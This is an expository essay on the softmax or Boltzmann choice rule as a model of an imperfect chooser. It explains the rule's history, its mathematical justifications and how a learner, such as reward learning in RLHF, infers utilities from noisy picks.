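# Softmax choice as a model of bounded rationality, and learning from imperfect choices of exemplars

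## What does the softmax model say about an imperfect chooser?

The softmax choice rule is a formula for the behaviour of someone who prefers good options to bad ones but still sometimes picks a bad one. It gives each option a probability that rises with how good the option is, and a single number, β, sets how steeply. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have worked with it under several names since the 1920s. In artificial intelligence it is usually called "Boltzmann rationality". Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of the field in which programs learn from rewards.

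A chooser faces a set of candidates and has a utility for each, a number for how good the candidate is by the chooser's own standard. The chooser picks one candidate as an exemplar of what is wanted. A learner sees the pick but not the utilities, and tries to infer the utilities from the pick. Machine learning researchers often call the chooser an "oracle", though it can make mistakes, and call utility "reward".

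Many kinds of behaviour fit this description, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. When a robot asks a person to compare two movements, those movements are the candidates, and the learner knows both. When the person demonstrates a movement, the candidates are all the movements they could have made. Nobody lists these, so the learner has to assume what they were, and may be wrong. Someone who presses a robot's off switch has also chosen between two candidates, since they could have let it continue.

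The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the idea that people choose within limits its modern form. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he complained that economic theory credited its "economic man" with a clear view of his circumstances, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which action would serve them best. Simon wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing power that real organisms have. The phrase "bounded rationality" came two years later, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024). The chooser in Simon's model sets an aspiration level and looks for an option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it, though a better one might have come a week later. Choosing this way can take far less effort. Simon roughly estimated that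 sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, but a search for a clearly winning position examined fewer than 100.

Softmax is a different model from Simon's. His paper contains no utility maximisation, as Giarlotta and Petralia point out, whereas softmax keeps the utilities and makes the best option the most likely choice rather than a certain one. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two ideas are equivalent. They represent Simon's chooser as one whose average utility falls short of the best by a fixed amount, and they show that each shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of β. The mathematics is sound, but it replaces a threshold that every choice must meet with an average over many choices. While the aspiration level is $15,000, Simon's seller always refuses $10,000, but a softmax seller sometimes accepts it. Softmax also leaves out the order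 in which offers arrive, which matters a great deal to Simon's seller. So "bounded rationality" here means only that the chooser has limits of some kind, which show up as noise, and this is less than Simon meant by it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that accurate inference about people's values needs richer models than this.

"Imperfect", then, means that the chooser sometimes picks a candidate it values less than another, not that it has bad taste or bad values. The errors have no bias beyond what the utilities explain, so two candidates of equal utility are always equally likely to be chosen.

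### The rule

The probability that the chooser picks candidate x is

P(x) = exp(βU(x)) / Σ exp(βU(y))

U(x) is the utility of x, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. β, the inverse temperature, is normally zero or more. The sum Σ runs over every candidate y in the set, including x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator is the weight of x, and because it is always positive, every candidate has some chance of being chosen, however low its utility.

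Suppose three exemplars, such as draft answers to a question, have utilities 3, 2 and 0. At β = 1 their weights are e³ ≈ 20.1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e⁰ = 1, which sum to about 28.5. Dividing each weight by the sum gives the probabilities in the middle row of this table, which total 101% because of rounding.

| β | Utility 3 | Utility 2 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
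| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |

At β = 0, utility has no influence and the chooser picks each draft with equal probability. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best draft approaches 1, or 1/2 each if two drafts tie for best. β can also be negative, which describes a chooser who favours worse drafts. Ortega and Braun (2012) call this "anti-rational" in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*.

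The rule is easier to think with as odds. Dividing P(x) by P(y) cancels the sum and leaves

P(x) / P(y) = exp(β(U(x) − U(y)))

At β = 1, the chooser picks the best draft over the second-best at odds of e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, and over the worst at odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. At β = 3, those odds rise to about 20 to 1 and 8,100 to 1. Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by e to the power β.

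This expression depends only on the differences between utilities, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. If every utility rises by 10, every weight in the numerator and denominator grows by the factor exp(10β), which cancels. Drafts worth 13, 12 and 10 therefore produce exactly the percentages in the table. A learner who watches the picks can infer which drafts are better, and by how much relative to the noise, but not whether the chooser thought all three were superb or all three were dreadful. Doubling all the utilities does change the probabilities, in the same way as doubling β, which complicates estimating β.

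The odds between two candidates also don't depend on any third. At β = 1, the chooser favours the second-best draft over the worst by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, whether or not the best draft is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and much of the argument for and against softmax depends on it.

### Cheap errors and costly ones

The obvious alternative to softmax is a chooser who errs at a fixed rate, taking the best candidate with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picking at random from the whole set. This rule is called ε-greedy in reinforcement learning. With ε at about 0.44, the ε-greedy chooser takes the best of the three drafts 71% of the time, just as softmax does at β = 1. But it splits its errors evenly, picking the decent draft and the worthless one about 15% of the time each, while softmax picks the decent draft 26% of the time and the worthless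 one under 4%. The ε-greedy chooser therefore loses more utility on average, 0.59 units per pick against 0.36 for softmax.

*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) identifies a weakness of ε-greedy, that its random picks land on the worst action as often as on any other, but uses it anyway because it is simple. Under this rule, the preference between two drafts also depends on which other drafts are available. The same fixed-rate chooser prefers the second-best draft to the worst by about 3.5 to 1 when the best is unavailable, but picks the two equally often when the best is available, because the rule treats all drafts other than the best alike.

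With two candidates, a softmax chooser makes fewer mistakes as the gap in value between them grows. At β = 1, it picks the worse candidate 48% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 27% when it is 1, 5% when it is 3 and 0.7% when it is 5. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead used a simulated chooser with a fixed error rate to test a learner that had to discover a simulated robot's task by asking which of two movements was better. That chooser gave the wrong answer with probability 0.2, however much better one movement was than the other.

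This seems right for errors of judgement, since people do find it harder to rank two similar essays than to tell an essay from a shopping list. It seems less right for slips. Ren and colleagues wanted to imitate unintended mistakes, such as misunderstanding the question, and the chance of misreading a question or clicking the wrong button doesn't depend on how much better one option is. At β = 3, softmax gives the worthless draft about one chance in 8,500 of being chosen, which seems too low once slips are included. When a human participant replaced the simulated chooser and answered 200 questions on each of three tasks, 6.2% of the answers were wrong. Either model can reproduce that average, so it can't settle which is better. It would help to know whether the mistakes clustered on the close calls.

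*Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), which studies how people choose between airlines over repeated purchases, uses ε-greedy throughout and re-estimates its models under softmax as a check.

### The effect of numbers

Adding poor options makes a softmax chooser less likely to pick the best one, even if β stays the same. Suppose one exemplar has utility 3 and the rest have utility 0. At β = 1, the good exemplar has a weight of about 20, and each of the others has a weight of 1. If there is only one other exemplar, the chooser picks the good one about 95% of the time. If there are 100 others, their combined weight is 100, and the probability of picking the good one falls to 20.1/120.1, or about 17%, although it is still 20 times as likely to be picked as any particular one of the others.

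The chooser is likely to pick a mediocre exemplar because there are so many of them, and only a wider utility gap or a higher β can offset their number. To have an even chance of being picked over the 100 mediocre exemplars at β = 1, the good exemplar would need a utility of about 4.6, the natural log of 100. If its utility stays at 3 but β rises to 3, the probability of picking it is nearly 99%. By contrast, a fixed-rate chooser with ε at 0.44 would pick the good exemplar about 56% of the time, whether there were 101 candidates or a million.

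Jeon and colleagues suppose that a person comparing two movements chooses between those two, while a person demonstrating a movement chooses from a vastly larger set. The same β therefore implies very different reliability in the two tasks. If most possible movements are bad, a model that assigns the demonstrator a modest β predicts mostly bad demonstrations.

There is a limit to the damage. Define the expected loss as the utility of the best candidate minus the average utility of the chooser's picks. Under softmax with n candidates and a positive β,

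expected loss ≤ log(n) / β

To prove the bound, let V be (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(y)), a softened maximum. The sum includes the best candidate's term, so V is at least the best utility. Rearranging the choice rule shows that V also equals the average utility of the picks plus H/β, where H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy over n candidates is at most log(n), so the average utility of the picks is at least the best utility minus log(n)/β.

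*Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives the bound in this form for a single softmax step. Pitis gives a version for sequences of decisions, which reduces to the same bound when there is only one decision. Pitis also proves that the chooser's actual return never falls as β rises.

The bound is loose. For the three drafts at β = 1, it is 1.10, while the actual loss is 0.36. For the 101 exemplars it is 4.6, which is useless because even the worst pick loses only 3; the actual loss is 2.5. The bound is useful for showing how loss scales, since it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log(n), so doubling β keeps the bound the same. A chooser can therefore cope with a very large candidate set if its reliability, β, grows in proportion to log(n).

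### One formula, several names

The oldest version of the softmax model covers choices between two items. Ernst Zermelo developed it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history. Each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and i beats j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). If πᵢ = exp(βUᵢ), this is softmax with two candidates. Statisticians have since applied the model to wine tasting, university rankings and the choice of fonts.

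In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce extended the form to sets of any size as part of a theory of individual choice. He started from an axiom about how the probabilities in a small set relate to those in a larger one. From it he derived a strength for each option, and the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options in the set. Economists arrived at the same expression when analysing choices between distinct alternatives, where the data record which option a person took and not how much of it. They call it multinomial or conditional logit, after McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Wise and Hausman wrote in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (1978) that it was the most widely used method for choices among several alternatives, but they thought its independence property quite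 unrealistic in many situations and proposed a replacement.

The name "Boltzmann" comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose nineteenth-century work on gases gave each state of a system a probability that falls exponentially with its energy, and falls more steeply at lower temperatures. Replacing negative energy with utility gives the choice rule, with β as one over the temperature, so choices become more erratic as the temperature rises. Some researchers write the rule with the temperature itself, so that a larger value means more noise, and readers need to check which version a paper uses. Ortega and Braun took the physics more seriously than most in 2012, and used it to describe a chooser for whom working out the best option takes effort.

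Work on language models still uses both names. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. They mostly show people two answers at a time, so they fit Bradley and Terry's formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls the same assumption Boltzmann rationality and describes it as still the standard model of human decisions in RLHF, usually with one fixed β for all the feedback.

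## Why should choice probabilities be exponential in utility?

Many non-exponential rules also make better options more likely. For example, a chooser could pick each draft answer with probability proportional to the square of its utility and would still pick good drafts more often than bad ones. Researchers defend the exponential with four arguments, which start from the consistency of the odds, errors of judgement, the effort of thinking, and how little an observer knows. All four lead to the same formula, but they differ on what the chooser is doing, and therefore on what a bad pick means.

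### Odds that fit together

Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their utilities, whatever else is on offer. Write ψ(d) for the odds of picking an option over another whose utility is lower by d. Now take three options, where a is better than b by d₁ and b is better than c by d₂. Multiplying the odds of a over b by the odds of b over c cancels P(b) and leaves the odds of a over c. The gap between a and c is d₁ + d₂, so

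ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If the odds rise with the gap, only an exponential satisfies this equation. Say a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1. Then a gap of 2 must give 9 to 1, and a gap of ½ must give √3 to 1, since two half-gaps make a whole one. The same reasoning fixes ψ at every fraction, and because ψ always rises, those values determine the rest. So ψ(d) = 3^d, which is exp(βd) with β = log 3, or about 1.1. Making the probabilities add up to 1 then gives the softmax rule. The square rule doesn't meet the initial requirement that the odds depend only on the gap. It gives odds of 9 to 4 for drafts worth 3 and 2, but only 169 to 144 for drafts worth 13 and 12, though the gap is 1 both times.

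Luce used this argument in 1959 and credited the technical proof to Adams and Messick, as Pitis notes. His own axiom assumes less. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states it as a rule about choosing in stages. The probability of picking an option from a large set equals the probability that the pick falls in a smaller set that contains it, times the probability of picking the option from that smaller set alone. For example, a diner's chance of ordering trout is the chance of ordering any fish times the chance of picking trout from a menu of fish. As long as no probability is zero, the axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it holds exactly when every option has a number α such that its probability is proportional to exp(α).

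Writing an option's strength as exp(α) adds no assumption, because any positive number is the exponential of something, and α is just the logarithm of the strength. The exponential is a substantive assumption only when utility has its own scale, such as points in a game. It then implies that the chooser is exactly as good at telling 1 point from 2 as at telling 1,001 from 1,002. This assumption is more demanding than Luce's axiom, which doesn't imply it.

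Pitis extends the argument from how often the chooser picks each option to what it is worth to have the choice. In standard expected utility theory, a choice is worth the average utility of the picks, which is 2.64 for drafts worth 3, 2 and 0 at β = 1. Removing the worthless draft raises this to 2.73, so an extra option can have negative value. Pitis rules this out by requiring that improving an option never lowers the value of the menu. A further condition ties an option's probability to the value the menu would lose without it, through one function that is the same for every menu. Given at least three options, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the requirement that better options are likelier, Pitis proves that the chooser must follow softmax and that the menu must be worth

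V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βU(y))

This is the softened maximum V from the proof of the loss bound, equal to the average utility of the picks plus an entropy term, H/β. The proof builds up a menu one option at a time. The total must be the same whether b or c is added first, so the value of each addition must be a logarithm. An option's probability is then 1 − exp(−β × the value lost by removing it). For the three drafts, V is 3.35, and it drops by 1.22 without the best draft. The formula gives 1 − exp(−1.22), or 71%, which matches how often the chooser picks that draft.

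So the menu is worth 3.35, although its best draft is worth only 3. Pitis calls the entropy term an option premium, the extra value of choosing rather than having an outcome imposed. But the theorem assumes that choosing has this value, and Pitis acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the condition linking probability to lost value. The theorem is also meant as a standard for designing artificial agents, whereas Luce wanted to model people. A learner trying only to explain someone's choices doesn't need the theorem, because the argument about odds already determines the probabilities.

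### Errors of judgement

In a random utility model, the chooser takes whichever option looks best, but misjudges how good each one is. Suppose the chooser adds an independent error to each utility and picks the option with the highest score. The result is exactly softmax if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the right. For a standard Gumbel error G, the probability that G is below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The score of x is

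S(x) = U(x) + G/β

with a fresh G for every option.

The quickest proof treats the choice as a race between Geiger counters. If G is a Gumbel error, then exp(−G) has the same distribution as the wait for the next click of a counter that clicks once a second on average. Therefore exp(−βS(x)), which equals exp(−G) / exp(βU(x)), has the same distribution as the wait for a counter that clicks exp(βU(x)) times a second on average. This rate is the softmax weight of x. The highest score corresponds to the shortest wait, so the chooser picks the option whose counter clicks first. The probability that a given counter clicks first is its share of the total rate, which is the softmax probability of its option. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023), on a mathematical model of a bookshelf, uses the same method to derive Luce's rule for whole rankings.

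Here β measures how accurately the chooser judges. The standard deviation of the errors is about 1.28/β, so doubling β halves the typical error.

Economists know this derivation from McFadden. The "error" in it can be a mistake, but it can also stand for merits that the chooser sees and the observer doesn't. A commuter who takes the slower bus may have misread the timetable or may like the view. The choice probabilities are the same either way, but the value the chooser gets is different. If the errors average zero, the winning score among the three drafts averages 3.35 at β = 1, which is Pitis's V again. A chooser whose errors are misjudgements expects 3.35 but gets 2.64 on average, while a chooser with hidden reasons gets the full 3.35 and never picks wrongly. A learner ought to correct the picks in the first case and respect them in the second, but can't tell from the picks alone which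 case it is in.

Hamilton and colleagues report Thompson and Singh's 1967 explanation of why errors might follow a Gumbel curve rather than the normal curve usually assumed in statistics. Suppose many small stimuli produce a person's impression of an option. If the impression is their average, it follows a normal curve. If it is the strongest of them, it follows one of three extreme-value curves, which is the Gumbel for most familiar kinds of stimulus. People who mark essays could plausibly judge an essay by its general quality, which on this account produces normal errors, or by its most striking passage, which produces Gumbel errors.

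Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved the converse. If independent errors from a single distribution give Luce's rule for choices among three options as well as between two, that distribution must be the Gumbel. He also derived the Gumbel from a weaker requirement than Luce's axiom, that copying every option the same number of times should leave the choice probabilities unchanged. For example, someone choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to take coffee if there were ten identical servings of each. Gumbel errors guarantee this because the highest of ten has the same distribution as a single one, shifted upwards by the same amount for each drink. The highest of ten normal errors varies less than a single one, so the copies would make people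 more likely to choose their favourite drink. The example assumes that people misjudge each identical cup independently, which is strange, and the softmax model works worst when options are nearly identical.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had assumed normal errors in 1927, which gives the model called probit. With two options and errors of standard deviation σ, the better option is chosen with probability Φ(d/(√2σ)), where d is the utility gap and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Softmax and probit are hard to tell apart when there are two options. This table gives the chance of picking the worse option under softmax at β = 1, and under probit with σ set so that the two models agree at a gap of 1.

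| Utility gap | Softmax | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.10% |

Softmax and probit differ only in how they treat gross errors, which are far rarer under probit. At a utility gap of 10, the probability of a wrong pick is still about one in 22,000 under softmax, but about one in 2.7 billion under probit. If someone picks an option that the learner thought was much worse, a learner who assumes normal errors has to conclude that its view of the utilities was wrong, while one who assumes softmax can treat the pick as a mistake.

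Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a probit model for the choices of a person whom an AI assistant is trying to help. They add that some of the noise may come from requiring an answer. In their alternative model, the person chooses only when the utility gap between the options exceeds a fixed limit of discernment, and otherwise declines. Forcing such a person to choose produces errors they would not make if they could decline.

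### Why two options are not enough

The argument from odds used three options, and so did Yellott's and Pitis's proofs. With only two, independence of irrelevant alternatives rules nothing out, because there is no third option to add or remove. The only remaining constraint is that the two probabilities add up to 1, so ψ(d) and ψ(−d) multiply to 1. Any probability curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is symmetrical about a gap of zero satisfies this constraint, including probit's.

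Comparing three items two at a time doesn't by itself show that choice probabilities are exponential in utility. In a single choice among a, b and c, the odds of a over c always equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. When people compare each pair separately, whether the odds multiply this way depends on how they choose. Suppose a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time. Softmax predicts that a beats c 90% of the time, and probit predicts 91%. It would take a few thousand comparisons of a with c to tell which is right.

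Because RLHF mostly relies on comparisons between two answers, developers can't justify the Bradley–Terry formula by independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Pitis describes the formula as natural in this setting but not forced. Hamilton and colleagues collect other reasons for using it. One is that, given who faced whom, counting each item's wins is then enough to learn everything the results can tell us about the items' strengths. Suppose a beat b, b beat c and c beat a. Reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win, so for the counts to be enough, the two sets of results must be equally likely. The odds of a beating c must therefore equal the odds of a beating b times the odds of b beating c, as they do in softmax. Making the data easy to summarise is a good reason to want the model to be true, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

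### Thinking that costs something

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun assume that the chooser has a default probability p₀(x) of picking each option x without thinking. Thinking changes these probabilities to p(x), and the larger the change, the more information processing it takes.

The form of the cost comes from an argument much like the one about odds. Suppose the cost of narrowing the options down to some target depends only on the probability of hitting the target by default, and that less likely targets cost more. Suppose too that narrowing down in two stages costs the same as doing it in one. A target with probability ½ × ½ must then cost twice as much as one with probability ½. The only cost that behaves this way is −(1/β) log(probability), where β sets the exchange rate between thinking and utility. Averaged over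 the final choice, the cost of moving from p₀ to p is 1/β times the divergence between them,

D(p, p₀) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

which is zero if p equals p₀ and positive otherwise. The chooser then maximises average utility minus this cost:

F(p) = Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) D(p, p₀)

To find the best p, let Z be the sum of p₀(x)exp(βU(x)) over all the options, and let p\*(x) be p₀(x)exp(βU(x))/Z. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β)(log(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + log Z). Putting this into F and collecting terms leaves

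F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) D(p, p\*)

The chooser can't change Z, so the best course is to make the divergence zero by setting p equal to p\*. The answer is therefore

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

If the default gives every option the same probability, this is ordinary softmax. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) points out that the choice rule is also Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and exp(βU(x)) as the likelihood.

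The default can matter a lot. Suppose that in the example of three drafts at β = 1, the chooser would by habit take the worthless one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. After thinking, the chooser picks the worthless draft 23% of the time, compared with under 4% under plain softmax. Two drafts of equal utility can also differ in probability. At any one value of β, a learner can't separate habit from taste, because multiplying an option's default probability by some factor has the same effect as adding a constant to its utility.

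*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that produces these probabilities without anyone calculating them. The chooser draws an option x at random from the default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − U\*)), where U\* is a target at least as high as the best utility available. If the chooser rejects the option, they draw again. In each round, the chance of drawing x and accepting it is p₀(x)exp(βU(x)) times a constant, so the accepted option follows the formula exactly. With a uniform default, β = 1 and a target of 3, the chooser accepts the best draft whenever it is drawn, the second-best 37% of the time and the worthless one 5% of the time, and looks at about two drafts on average.

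The search can be very short compared with the number of options. Ortega and colleagues simulate it with a million options, whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 50, the search ends after about 99 inspections on average and finds an option with a utility of about 0.98. Finding the best option would take a million inspections. The search would take no longer with a billion options spread in the same way.

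The logarithm is harder to defend as a measure of effort. A random search takes eight draws on average to find a target of probability ⅛ and two to find one of probability ½. The longer search takes four times as long, but its logarithmic penalty is only three times as large, and this gap widens as searches get longer. Someone who inspects options one at a time, with effort proportional to the time spent, would face a different penalty and so choose by a different formula.

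Economists reach the same formula through rational inattention, in which the chooser doesn't know the utilities and gives up some utility to learn about them. Pitis cites Matějka and McKay, who showed in 2015 that softmax follows if the utility given up is proportional to the information the chooser takes in. The default here is how often the chooser picks each option on average, across all the situations that might arise. It depends on what the chooser expects, and the researcher doesn't have to supply it as a habit. A shopper who expects a brand to be poor gives it little attention, and often misses it even when it is the best on the shelf.

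### What an observer should assume

The appendix to Jeon and colleagues' paper derives the softmax from what an observer knows, without assuming anything about what happens in the chooser's head. Suppose the observer knows only the utilities of the options and the chooser's average shortfall from the best one. Many sets of probabilities fit these facts. For the three drafts and a shortfall of 0.365, the chooser might pick the best draft 88% of the time and the worthless one otherwise, or the best 63.5% of the time and the second-best otherwise. Each of these assumes that the chooser never picks one of the drafts, which the observer doesn't know. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957, is to adopt the most spread-out probabilities that fit the facts. Here they are 71%, 26% and 4%, the softmax probabilities at β = 1.

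Softmax has higher entropy than any other choice probabilities with the same average utility. This follows from the account in which thinking takes effort. With a uniform default, the divergence is a constant minus the entropy H, so softmax maximizes average utility plus H/β.

It is doubtful whether this supports the model as people use it. A learner doesn't know the utilities, because it is trying to infer them. It could assume that the shortfall is 0.365 whatever the utilities are, but then β would have to change with each hypothesis about them. For example, if the candidates are one exemplar worth 3 and a hundred worth 0, a shortfall of 0.365 requires a β of about 2.2, not 1. In practice learners usually hold β fixed and let the shortfall vary, but the argument justifies fixing the shortfall instead.

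Hamilton and colleagues describe a version for pairs, developed by Henery and by Joe in the 1980s, that avoids this problem. It requires only that each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which the observer can see. The maximum-entropy probabilities are then those of the Bradley–Terry model. But one must still justify maximizing entropy, and Luce doubted that the principle applied to choice.

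### Is a softmax chooser really bounded?

Simon's chooser can stop at the first acceptable option, but someone who followed the softmax formula literally would have to find the utility of every option, exponentiate each one, divide by the total to get probabilities, and draw an option at random using them. Once they knew all the utilities, they could choose the option with the highest. Following the formula is therefore no easier than choosing perfectly rationally, and it gives a worse result on average.

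Accounting for the effort of thinking seems to make the chooser's problem harder, because finding the best trade-off between utility and effort is harder than finding the best option. Solving that problem also takes effort, which the chooser would have to weigh too, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun raise this objection themselves. They reply that the chooser searches until time or patience runs out, without weighing anything, and an observer describes the resulting picks as if they balanced utility against effort. The formula describes the pattern of the choices, and the process that produces them may be quite different.

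This is a fair reply if a search that takes little effort produces the pattern. The accept-or-reject search produces it only if its target is at least as high as the best available utility. With a target of 2 for the three drafts, the chooser accepts both good drafts on sight and picks each 47% of the time, which isn't softmax and is more like Simon's chooser. With a target of 10, to be safe, the search takes about 2,300 draws to choose among three drafts. So the chooser needs to know roughly how good the best option is before looking, which Simon's house seller doesn't need to know.

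Ortega and Braun also consider a search that needs no target, in which the chooser draws m options at random and keeps the best. They treat m as the counterpart of β, and prove that the search's choice probabilities and softmax's approach each other exponentially fast as m grows. This is weaker support for softmax than it sounds, since both rules eventually pick the best option almost every time and would have to converge anyway. But the probabilities can also be close at small m. Someone who draws three times from the three drafts, with repeats allowed, gets the best 70% of the time, the second-best 26% and the worthless one 4%, which is almost exactly softmax at β = 1.

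But this chooser uses only the order of the drafts. If the second-best were worth 2.9 instead of 2, its percentages would stay the same, whereas softmax would give 51%, 46% and 3%. For a continuous range of options, the match is exact only if utility is the logarithm of the share of options that are worse. A learner who mistook the best-of-three chooser for a softmax one with β = 1 would always infer that the best draft was about 1 unit better than the second-best, and the second-best about 1.9 units better than the worst, whatever the real gaps were.

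## What can a learner infer from imperfect choices?

The softmax rule gives the probability of each choice when the utilities are known. A learner that observes a choice can use the rule to infer the utilities, by calculating how probable that choice would have been under each hypothesis about them. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood of the hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after observing the choice equal the odds before it times the ratio of their likelihoods.

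Suppose someone picks one of three draft answers, which are short, medium and long. The learner initially thinks the chooser is equally likely to prefer brevity or detail. The drafts are worth 3, 2 and 0 respectively to a chooser who prefers brevity, and 0, 2 and 3 to one who prefers detail. At β = 1, a chooser who prefers brevity picks the short draft 71% of the time, and one who prefers detail picks it under 4% of the time. Seeing someone pick the short draft therefore multiplies the odds that they prefer brevity by e³, or about 20, which raises the probability from 50% to 95%. At β = 0.2, the same pick multiplies the odds by only e^0.6, or about 1.8, which raises the probability to 65%. If they pick the medium draft, the probability stays at 50% for any β, because both kinds of chooser are equally likely to pick it.

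A pick shows only that a draft compares well with the others. Suppose the learner adds a third hypothesis, that the chooser values every draft at 3. The chooser who likes brevity also values the short draft at 3. Picking it still favours the brevity hypothesis over the new one by about 2 to 1 at β = 1, because a chooser who values all three drafts equally would pick the short one only a third of the time.

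Under the two original hypotheses, the chooser likes either brevity or detail. If the chooser picks the short draft four times and the long draft once, a learner who assumes perfect choice must reject both hypotheses, because each rules out one of the picks. A softmax learner at β = 1 multiplies the odds on brevity by e³ for each short pick and divides them by e³ for the long one, which gives e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1, for brevity. The long pick isn't very surprising, since a chooser who likes brevity picks the long draft at least once in five tries about 22% of the time. At β = 0.2, the same five picks give odds of about 6 to 1.

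Jeon and colleagues treat each pick by a perfect chooser as a constraint that no other candidate has a higher utility, so the learner discards any hypothesis that violates a constraint. When β is finite, the chooser sometimes picks a worse candidate, so no number of picks can reduce a hypothesis's probability to exactly zero.

This tolerance can leave the learner confident in a hypothesis that fits the picks badly. Forty picks of the short draft and 37 of the long also favor brevity by 8,100 to 1, because only the difference of three matters. But at β = 1, under both hypotheses one of these drafts should be picked 20 times as often as the other, so neither fits a chooser who picks them almost equally often. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses the learner has thought of, so the learner has to check separately whether the winner predicts the picks at all well.

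### Combining many choices

The learner combines picks by multiplying their probabilities. Each pick can have its own candidate set and its own β, so Jeon and colleagues can include a demonstration, a correction and a press of the off switch in one product. Multiplying is valid only if the picks are independent given the utilities, meaning an error in one pick doesn't make an error in another more or less likely.

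The simplest way to use the product is maximum likelihood, which takes the utilities that make the observed picks most probable. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over the picks xᵢ:

log L = Σᵢ [βU(xᵢ) − log Σ exp(βU(y))]

The inner sum runs over the candidates for that pick. Suppose utility is linear, meaning that it adds up measurable features of an exemplar, such as its length and its number of examples, each multiplied by an unknown weight. The term βU(xᵢ) is then linear in the weights. The log of the sum of exponentials never curves downwards, so subtracting it leaves a function that never curves upwards. A program that keeps adjusting the weights uphill on such a function can't get stuck on a lower peak.

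For each weight, the slope of log L is β times the difference between the feature's total in the actual picks and its expected total under the model. At the maximum, the slopes are zero, so the two totals match. For example, if length is one of the features and the chosen drafts average 300 words, the fitted model also predicts an average of 300 words.

There may still be no single best answer. If longer drafts always contain more examples in exact proportion, the learner can't tell which of the two the chooser likes. When every exemplar has its own utility instead of a sum of features, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) notes that the peak is unique if a chain of comparisons connects all the exemplars and the learner fixes the arbitrary constant. If one draft beats another in four comparisons out of five, the best estimate of the gap in utility is log(4)/β, or about 1.4/β.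 If the chooser never errs and the draft wins all five, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the best estimate is infinite. A prior that makes enormous gaps unlikely solves this. When a neural network computes the utilities, they are no longer linear in its weights, so the likelihood is no longer guaranteed to be free of false peaks.

Maximum likelihood gives one answer and doesn't show how many others fit almost as well. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a probability distribution over rewards from an expert's demonstrations. Their likelihood is a product of softmax terms, one for each action, in which the utility of an action is the total future reward if the expert takes it and then acts perfectly. They explicitly assume that the actions are independent given these utilities. Calculating the distribution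 exactly is impossible except in a few special cases, so they approximate it. Their program can learn from the raw pixels of two Atari games. They estimate the whole distribution partly because several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, however many demonstrations the learner sees.

Repeated picks add evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose the learner asks for a pick from the three drafts five times, and the chooser remembers the first answer and repeats it. A learner who treats the picks as independent computes odds of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million to 1, when the evidence supports only 20 to 1. The learner overcounts the evidence in the same way if the chooser misreads a draft and never looks at it again.

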